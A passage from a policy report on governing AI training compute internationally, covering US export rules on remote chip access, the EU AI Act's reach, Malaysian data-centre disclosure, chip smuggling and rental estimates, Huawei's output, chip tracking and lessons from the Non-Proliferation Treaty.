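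758 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

| Training run | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's proposed ban) | 39 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU systemic-risk threshold) | 386 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California's threshold) | 10.6 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 53 years |

A Chinese developer that stayed just below the limit could exceed MIRI's threshold in under six weeks, but would need more than a year to reach the EU's. Any run near today's frontier in a single foreign data centre would far exceed the limit.

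BIS appears to add together everything a data centre provides to all covered companies. Ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would therefore put a data centre over the limit. One customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any operator exceeding the limit. A training run across all ten sites would require the sites to share work, so they would probably count as linked. But the customer could use each site for separate experiments or for serving users, which together take up most of a developer's compute.

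### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS had published a much broader rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

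The Diffusion Rule allowed each customer 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. The 2026 limit is less than half that, but it restricts only what data centres provide to companies linked to the embargoed countries. The Diffusion Rule would also have slowed the growth of compute in dozens of states with no such links. The chip industry's US trade association objected that the rule amounted to worldwide licensing with country quotas, whatever the purpose of the chips or the size of the cluster (SIA, 2025).

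The broader rule would have been the more useful model for a compute body, because its scope did not depend on hostility to particular countries. Under section 744.24, a developer from India or Nigeria can rent any number of chips if it has no ties to an embargoed country. If such a country stayed out of the body, members could not use the section to control its developers.

Members could use the same method for safety by licensing chips only for data centres that follow the body's training rules. BIS already attaches conditions to chip exports. In January 2026, the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended BIS's presumption against exporting certain chips to China. One condition, set out in the Federal Register (2026), requires the recipient to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

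But an arrangement built on one member's export policy would be exposed to changes in that policy. The US abandoned the Diffusion Rule within four months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the replacement. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

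### The European Union's market

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, even for free, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. A Chinese developer that offers a free chatbot in France as part of its business has the same basic duties as OpenAI. Most developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the technical documents and deals with the regulators.

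Developers can avoid the EU AI Act by staying out of the EU market. The Act does not normally apply to a model that a foreign company sells only at home or uses only for its own internal work. Some companies have withheld models from Europe. In 2024, Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that could read images excluded individuals and companies based in the EU.

If a developer clearly excludes the EU but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission's guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider. That company may then have to document or assess a model it did not train, without the developer's help.

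Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, evaluate models and order them withdrawn from the market. These powers were four months old in December 2026, so it is still unclear how well they work against a foreign developer that refuses to cooperate. Under the Digital Services Act, a comparable law for online platforms, the Commission fined X in December 2025, almost two years after opening its case. US officials condemned that fine as an attack on American companies and would probably also object to a fine on a US AI developer.

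Laws that apply to any model sold in members' markets are well suited to commercial developers, which want European customers to help pay for their models. Such laws could considerably raise the share of training compute covered without any new members. They do little about the largest training run outside the arrangement, because a secret or military project needs no customers. They may also take effect too late, because a developer ordered to withdraw a model from sale has already trained it and still has the weights.

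### Rules in the host state

The host state has the enforcement powers that foreign regulators lack, but it may know little about what its data centres do. In Malaysia, for example, which is one of the main places where Chinese companies rent chips, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 12 November 2026 that a new law would require data centres to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), he later limited the requirement to chips subject to US export controls. A separate data-centre bill is due to go to parliament in 2027.

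If operators disclosed both their chips and their electricity use, officials could compare the two. They would have reason to investigate an operator that drew 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but declared only 2,000 H100s. But operators would have to declare only US-controlled chips, so the site might legally hold thousands of undeclared Huawei chips. This gap makes the check much weaker, and it means an international body could not use the disclosures as a complete register.

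Data on chips and electricity would not show who is using the machines either. Johari's ministry said it did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. An analyst at the Malaysian bank MBSB told the newspaper that operators had never had to disclose their customers and that confidentiality agreements bind most of them. Some companies provide only the building, power and cooling, while their tenants own the servers and may rent them to others. These companies may not know who is training what on the servers, although the US rule depends on their being able to find out.

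Malaysia has otherwise cooperated. Johari told operators to comply with the US rule and said the government would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. The economic cost seems bearable. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* cites CIMB Bank's worst-case estimate that the restrictions would take 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027.

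Malaysia's government objects to the rule's unequal treatment of investors. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that on 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. This is almost the reverse of the US position, which exempts American firms from the five-country licence and applies it to the others. If Malaysia refused to help enforce the rule against non-US companies, the US would have to rely on suppliers' checks and the threat to cut off chips.

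### Legal challenges and countermeasures

US lawyers also question whether BIS has the power to regulate rented computing. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that the agency's regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its authority to cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. Opponents can argue that BIS's support for the bill implies that it lacks this power now.

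BIS can reply that section 744.24 regulates chips, not services. Whether exporting a chip requires a licence can depend on how the recipient will use it, and renting the chip to a Chinese developer is one possible use. This argument is strongest for new shipments. It is weaker when the use of an installed chip changes, because BIS has to treat the chip as transferred even though it stays in its rack. It is weakest for services that began before the rule existed.

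BIS has also reinterpreted section 744.23, which since 2023 has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says the rule has always covered chips in third countries if a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of the data centre's compute. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". Many operators had relied on the earlier advice, and a court might well consider it unfair to penalise them.

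A legally doubtful rule can restrict training for some time, because a court may not review it soon. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's decisions from the statute under which companies usually challenge US agencies, so an operator might have to wait until BIS penalised it and then contest the penalty. Until then, most suppliers will probably comply, because losing a customer would hurt them less than losing their export privileges.

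China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures if the US "insist[s] on going its own way", according to the Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China could act on the threat as early as January 2027, when the trade truce between the two countries expires (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*).

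China can also put legal pressure on the operators. Under rules from 2021, its commerce ministry can forbid compliance with foreign laws that it considers improperly extraterritorial, and a company that loses money because another obeyed such a law can sue in a Chinese court. A data-centre company with business in both countries could then be penalised by the US for keeping a Chinese customer or sued in China for dropping one. Such a company would probably follow the law of the country whose chips, customers and capital it needed more.

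### One training run, link by link

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 5,000 H100s from a Malaysian company in Johor for 100 days. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, the chips perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Their combined TPP is about 79 million, more than six times the US limit. The developer plans to sell the model in China and Europe.

| Link | State with a claim | What that state could do |
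|---|---|---|
| Site: Johor | Malaysia | Inspect the data centre, demand records or stop the run |
| Owner of the chips: a Malaysian company | Malaysia | Regulate the rental contract |
| Developer: a company based in China | China | Order the company to register, change or abandon the run |
| Market: China and the EU | China and the EU | Set conditions for sale, impose fines or order withdrawal |
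| Origin of the chips: the US | United States | Refuse a licence, penalise those involved or stop future supplies |

Malaysia has the most direct power over the training run, but its planned disclosure rules cover chips and electricity, not training, so it would know the chips were there but might not know what they were being used for.

How US law applies depends on timing. If the chips have not yet been delivered, the supplier needs a licence under section 744.24 and a second one because Malaysia is one of the five countries. If the chips were already in Johor for a different customer, the Malaysian owner needs a licence for the change of use. If the Chinese developer was renting them before 19 November 2026, the owner has until mid-February to apply. In this last case, the US has only a disputed legal claim and the threat to withhold future chips, and the 100-day run might finish before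 BIS acts.

The EU could require the developer to assess the model's risks and report its training compute, but it could not stop the run in Johor. It could no longer impose these requirements if the developer decided to sell only in China.

If the US and the EU were the members of a compute body and applied its rules through every link available to them, the run would count as covered even though the site, the owner and the developer were all outside member states. If China were also a member, it could regulate the developer directly, and the run would stay within reach of members' laws wherever it moved.

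An American owner would give the US another link, through nationality, and would exempt the chips from the five-country licence but not from section 744.24. If the developer switched to Huawei chips at the same site, the link through section 744.24 would disappear, and under the current plan Malaysia would not require the operator to declare the chips. If the developer moved the run to Huawei's data centre at Horinger and sold the model only in China, every link would be to China, and no other government could regulate the run without Beijing's consent.

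## Control of chip supply, and the chips that non-members obtain anyway

Members have no say over a training run at Horinger, but they can influence the number and quality of chips such a site receives. Withholding chips requires the cooperation of the few states whose companies make advanced chips, or the machines and parts used to make them, but not the non-member's consent.

### Where members could cut the supply

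An AI chip passes through several countries before it reaches a data centre. A company, usually American, designs the circuits. TSMC prints them on silicon in Taiwan with ASML's lithography machines, producing a logic die, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. Most leading AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed data to the die fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC then mounts dies and memory on a common base, a step called advanced packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten know of no other company that does advanced packaging at comparable scale and with as few defects.

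| Step | Main suppliers | State | What a non-member could gain if that state did not cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States | The newest finished chips, at once |
| Logic dies and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Dies with about twice the transistor density of Chinese ones |
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands | Advanced factories of its own, some years later |
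| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | More chips of its own design, within months |

To train a model, a non-member needs only finished chips. To make its own, it has to get through every step, so one supplier state's absence helps it most if that state sells whatever the non-member is shortest of. For China in 2026, that is memory, according to Epoch AI's September comparison of Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, with Nvidia. Epoch splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese memory alone into two factors:

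gap in output = gap in usable memory × gap in compute per gigabyte of memory

For 2026 the factors are 73 and 2.7, which multiply to a gap of almost 200. For 2028 Epoch forecasts factors of 11 and 9, or a gap of about 100. The first factor falls because Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, and the second rises because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. If that is right, South Korea is the supplier whose absence would do the most damage now, and by 2028 Taiwan and the Netherlands will matter about as much.

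Epoch also calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home in 2028, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100e to roughly 11 million, about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch considers smuggling on that scale, worth over $40 billion, implausible. But if South Korea stayed out of the arrangement, its companies could sell that much HBM openly, provided they had it to spare.

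Makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently have little to spare. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists packaging and HBM, not logic dies, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. While the shortage lasts, a ban on sales to Chinese customers costs a memory maker little, because it can sell the same memory to Nvidia. In a glut, the ban would reduce its sales, and its government would face more pressure to leave the arrangement.

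A ban also takes effect late if buyers expect it and stockpile beforehand. Chinese firms accumulated about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months of 2024, just before US controls on it began. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out only in 2026. If an international body overseeing compute debated a supply ban in public for a year, non-members could stockpile in the same way.

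The list of necessary suppliers can also grow. Because China cannot buy the best lithography machines, Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic in its AI chips from 2030. The machines that bond the layers come from firms such as Besi in the Netherlands and EV Group in Austria, which is not among the five states whose participation Belfield considers necessary. Export controls do not cover these machines, and China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter.

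Members would bear some of the cost of a cut-off themselves. Epoch AI traced chips using tables of what industries buy from each other, and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the US. That favours the US in a confrontation, but the US is still substantially exposed.

### Smuggled chips

US controls on chip sales to China, in force since October 2022, provide the best evidence of how much gets through a ban. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

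Epoch estimated how many chips, in H100 equivalents, had been smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of Chinese grey-market sellers by the volume each seems to handle and added an allowance for chips that bypass them, which gave 700,000.

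The largest unknown is what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch assumes about a quarter, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two alleged cases, one involving employees of the US server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up almost nine tenths of the alleged total, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

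The two estimates are also not fully independent, since some of the same chips probably appear in both. Averaging them produced a narrower range than either had alone, but that is partly a result of the arithmetic, so the true uncertainty may be wider than the published range.

Other estimates are lower but compatible. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* started from that number and arrived at 452,000 H100e through 2025, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch also took part of its market model from the think tank, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it seems. A single discovery can also change the result considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when news of the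 Supermicro case broke.

In September, Epoch AI published a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade. Unlike evidence from individual cases, this gap does not depend on investigators finding a case. At the price per H100e implied by the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e, over a quarter of Epoch's median. But some of the servers may have contained no AI chips, and customs offices sometimes record the same goods differently for innocent reasons.

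Seizures and shipping documents account for far less. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. Converted at the same price, each is about 750 H100e, or 0.1 per cent of Epoch's median. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and says its totals are almost certainly too low.

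Smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, according to Epoch's median estimates. The world's stock of AI compute also tripled in 2025, so enforcement at best kept the smuggled share from growing much.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies could lawfully rent advanced chips abroad until the US rule of November 2026, so they had no need to hide it. Yet estimates of renting are even vaguer than estimates of smuggling, because cloud companies do not disclose their customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

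*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives the widest range for Chinese rentals, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. King started from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and subtracted sales to China and to companies without a cloud business, which left 16 million. Subtracting what the leading US developers use left 11 million, and sorting out the smaller owners reduced that to about 9 million. This figure covers the whole rental market, including chips rented by the rest of the world, so it is an upper bound on Chinese use. The lower figure is the sum of the rentals that journalists have reported. King thinks actual use is probably close to the lower figure, if those reports are accurate.

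ChinaTalk added up the clusters that Chinese companies are known to use abroad, gave each a range, and scaled up the total to account for undiscovered clusters. Its median estimate is 1.03 million H100e. The table compares this figure with ChinaTalk's estimates for the other sources of Chinese compute.

| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
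| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Rented chips are over a third of this total, whereas ChinaTalk's November article put them at roughly a fifth. Two other estimates give the total some support. A companion ChinaTalk article worked backwards from what China's models need and also reached about 2.8 million, though its author admits to a good deal of guessing and says both articles could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's figures imply for chips inside China.

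By ChinaTalk's median estimates, about two thirds of the compute available to China came from foreign suppliers, through purchase, smuggling or rental. States that controlled those suppliers could therefore have withheld a large share of China's compute, but they appear to have withheld much less than their rules suggested.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. A B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so at 40 per cent of their rated speed these chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 77 days. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such distances, but this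 objection seems weak because a run can take place entirely inside one foreign data centre.

Many of the Southeast Asian contracts run for five to seven years, according to Carnegie. A ban that spared existing contracts would let Chinese customers keep using those chips into the 2030s. But renting gives the owner more control than selling, because the owner can cut off a customer within hours but can't easily take back a chip after selling it. Members who want to keep some control over a non-member's training might reasonably prefer renting to selling, as long as they know who the customers are.

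### Home production

Chips that a non-member makes itself are the hardest for members to control. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would therefore provide under 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's, and no more than 6 per cent even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges. Epoch based its Huawei estimate on how much memory the company could obtain from each source and how many chips that memory would support. The Wall Street Journal separately reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million.

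Part of this output depends on foreign memory. About 430,000 of the chips use HBM that Huawei stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025, and another 80,000 use memory smuggled in 2026. Based on rated speeds, these chips account for roughly two fifths of Huawei's compute in 2026. Epoch expects that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, will make around 1 million H100e a year by 2028, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output by then. By ChinaTalk's count, other Chinese designers contributed a little over a fifth of all Chinese-made compute.

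The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank that argued for keeping the controls, earlier estimated Huawei at 5 per cent of Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It assumed 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, which it called very aggressive and double the highest public estimate. But SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had already put the 2025 figure at 805,000, and Epoch's is 800,000, so the Council's assumption was probably about right. Informed observers differed by a factor of two about the current year, so forecasts for 2028 deserve some caution.

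For a single training run, the size of the largest site matters more than national output. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements that the Inner Mongolian data centre had 81,000 H100e in August 2026, somewhat below the rough figure used earlier. That is four times its capacity in June 2025. Epoch AI has found that the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre doubles every seven months, so Horinger kept pace with the record over those 14 months. It is unlikely to keep doing so, because Epoch AI projects that it will have 141,000 H100e in early 2028. That would be a rise of about 75 per cent in 18 months, while the record would grow almost sixfold if its past trend continued.

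### Whether denial strengthens a rival's industry

A country that cannot buy foreign chips becomes a captive market for its own chip makers, and critics of export controls argue that this helps the industry the controls are meant to hold back. Huawei's revenue is consistent with that argument. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that the company expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. The article also reports orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and a collapse in Nvidia's share of the Chinese market.

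Export controls could also lead Huawei to improve its chips. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia improved its own largely because demanding customers kept exposing its faults. If the controls push Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, those developers will help Huawei improve its software in the same way. Epoch AI also described Huawei's links between chips as catching up, although they had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's.

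So far, however, having more customers has not led Chinese chipmakers to produce enough chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories can barely keep up with orders. When memory limits production, extra demand lets Huawei charge and invest more, but Huawei cannot make more chips with the same amount of memory. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but returned to Nvidia chips after failing to complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a tour of leading Chinese AI companies, concludes that a shortage of compute is holding them back.

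An arrangement that withheld only finished chips would give Chinese chipmakers a protected market and let them buy the lithography machines and memory they need to supply it. Refusing to sell those machines and memory as well keeps Huawei from meeting the demand for Chinese chips.

The critics may still be right about the longer term. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, China greatly expands its memory production and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 alone, not much less than the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. It is unclear how much of that growth the controls would have caused, because China was already subsidising its chip makers before 2022. Through 2028, at least, the controls probably deprive China of far more compute than they lead it to produce. A body that relied on denying chips would have to expect this approach to become less effective after that.

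### How fast the share outside falls

Suppose non-members hold 10 per cent of the world's AI compute and receive nothing more, while the members' stock grows 2.5 times a year. After t years, the non-members' share is:

share outside = 10 ÷ (10 + 90 × 2.5ᵗ)

The share falls to 4.3 per cent after one year and 1.7 per cent after two. The growth rate is Epoch AI's figure for quarterly chip sales since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. This rate measures growth in additions to the stock, but when additions grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. Epoch's figures for growth in total capacity are 2.6 times in the latest year and 3.3 times a year since 2022.

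The assumption that non-members receive nothing is less realistic. The next table starts from a world stock of 20 million H100e, of which non-members have 2 million. In the second row, non-members gain 1.36 million a year, the sum of Huawei's 2026 output and smuggling at the 2025 pace. In the third row, they also rent a constant 1.03 million from members.

| What non-members obtain | Share at the start | After one year | After two years |
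|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 10% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Home-made and smuggled chips | 10% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Home-made, smuggled and rented chips | 15% | 9.1% | 4.9% |

Even with all three gaps open, non-members' share of compute falls by about two thirds in two years, almost entirely because members' own stocks grow. An arrangement meant to slow everyone down could not count on that fall. If a compute body froze its members' chip stocks at 18 million H100e, home-made and smuggled chips would raise non-members' share from 10 per cent to almost 16 per cent in the first year.

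The largest run outside behaves quite differently. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, the 2 million H100e that non-members already have could perform:

2,000,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

If someone could use all these chips together perfectly, 10²⁶ FLOP would take 125,000 seconds, or about a day and a half. In practice the chips are of many types and are spread across many owners and sites. Horinger alone, with 81,000 H100e, would need 36 days. Cutting off new supplies does not lengthen either time, because the chips are already there.

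Epoch AI says that chips generally last several years but that their exact lifespan is disputed. If a tenth of the non-members' chips failed each year without being replaced, the day and a half would become 43 hours after two years. The non-members' share would have fallen from 10 to 1.4 per cent, but their largest run would have shrunk by less than a fifth. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, that smaller run would match what would have taken about seven times the original run's compute two years earlier.

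Withholding chips therefore does more to keep non-members from matching the leaders than to keep them from training a model of a given level of danger. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, members needed to withhold the chips before the non-member bought them, so a cut now would be too late. If it takes 10²⁸, non-members would need about five months using their whole stock at the same 40 per cent, and Horinger would need almost ten years, so a cut in supply could still keep them from training one.

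### What registration and tracking could detect

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would track every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Few factories make such chips, so officials could count the chips at the source and look for any that failed to arrive. If the system missed none, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before tracking began.

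A chip register with regular inspections would reveal a discrepancy like the one reported at Megaspeed, even if no one knew where the chips had gone. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, and Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove diversion, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of those chips reached China.

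Older chips would be harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100e to particular large companies. Another 1.1 million were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller known owners or unknown ones. If 1 per cent of those 3.4 million were in one undeclared cluster, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under three months. Chips that predate the register would make up only about a sixth of the world's compute after two years of 2.5-fold annual growth, but they could still perform such a run.

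Tracking that starts at members' factories would also miss chips made in China. These chips are somewhat easier to find by other means because they use more electricity. Horinger draws 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100e, about twice the power per H100e that Koopmanschap and Barten assume for Nvidia chips. If satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, they could find Huawei clusters as small as about 5,000 H100e, compared with about 10,000 H100e for Nvidia clusters.

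Even a complete register would not reveal rentals such as Tencent's, because it would correctly list those 15,000 chips as owned by a Japanese cloud provider and in their declared locations.

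## Nuclear and arms-export arrangements and the states outside them

Proposals for governing compute rely on registers, inspections and supply bans. Governments have used all three against the spread of nuclear weapons for more than half a century, so there is a record of how they work on states that cheat or refuse to join.

### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The US, Russia, the UK, France and China meet this definition. The treaty text, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2026), forbids these five to give nuclear weapons to anyone or to help other states make them. All other parties promise not to acquire such weapons and must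 accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, the treaty recognises their right to nuclear energy and commits every party to negotiate towards disarmament.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team's offer of access to shared computing clusters also provides a benefit in exchange for restraint, but this exchange is harder to arrange with chips than with nuclear fuel. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched far too weakly for a bomb, so a supplier can provide the benefit without most of the danger. The chips that run a bank's chatbot can also train a prohibited model, and slower chips can do the same work if there are enough of them. Far more industries use chips than uranium, so members would also lose more trade by withholding chips.

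### Gaps of membership and gaps of scope

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and all three have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not confirm this. South Sudan has not joined either. The usual count of 191 parties includes North Korea, whose withdrawal in 2003 "remains legally contested", according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

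These absences leave far fewer warheads uncovered than the treaty's own exemptions do. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the world total at 12,241 warheads in January 2025, a figure that Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) repeats. By the institute's country estimates, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea had about 490 of them, or 4 per cent. The other 96 per cent belonged to the five members whose weapons the treaty does not prohibit. A compute treaty that exempted the US and China as founders would leave a similar gap, since they host about 82 per cent of AI compute.

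Disputes over both gaps have made the NPT hard to develop further. Its parties meet every five years or so to review it and adopt a final document only if all agree. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without one, the third failure in a row, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The last success was in 2010. Jiji attributes the 2026 failure to differences over disarmament, whereas Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran. Drafters had already deleted a reference to Iran's non-compliance, expressions of concern about North Korea, and a call for the US and Russia to negotiate a new limit on their arsenals.

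The treaty nevertheless remains in force, and it can last without amendment because the physics of a bomb does not change. If algorithms improved threefold a year, however, a compute threshold could lose most of its effect in about four years, less than the time between two review conferences. Thresholds that a compute body could revise only unanimously would probably become obsolete.

### Withdrawal and defiance

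Any party may leave the NPT with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea joined in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992, and inspectors soon found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 but suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it needed to give only the one remaining day of notice. The UN Security Council did not impose sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea tested its first bomb.

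Three months' notice would give even less protection in a compute treaty. Huawei's data centre at Horinger could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 36 days, so a state could train a prohibited model before its withdrawal took effect. The MIRI draft addresses this weakness by requiring a departing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, but the state would have to cooperate after deciding to leave.

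Iran is still a party to the NPT, but inspectors cannot verify much of what it has declared. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations, and Israel and the US bombed Iran's nuclear sites soon afterwards (Alvira, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, 2026). Inspectors have since been to the Bushehr power plant but to none of the bombed sites. The agency therefore does not know what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). With further enrichment, that would be enough for up to ten weapons. The agency has also never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan and does not know exactly where it is (JNS, *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*).

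The IAEA board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. On 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study leaving the NPT. Members of parliament had introduced a withdrawal bill in March (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran : l'Assemblée des experts veut examiner une sortie du TNP* (2026)). On 15 November a deputy foreign minister ruled out inspections of the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. Iran maintains that it is fulfilling its obligations, but the IAEA says Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement "under any circumstances" (Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume*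 (2026)).

Iran's case is a failure of compliance, since Iran is a member of the treaty and its nuclear material is within the treaty's scope. In the formula for the effective share, s and j are both 1, but e is close to zero. The case also shows a risk of enforcement by force, which the MIRI Technical Governance Team includes among its responses to defiant states. The strikes may have delayed Iran's nuclear programme, since IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants. But they also ended inspectors' access to the uranium. An attack on a data centre could likewise leave surviving chips in unknown places. Those chips would be somewhat easier to find than uranium, because they need power and cooling to be of use. They also wear out in several years, whereas enriched uranium stays usable for far longer.

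### Three kinds of safeguards

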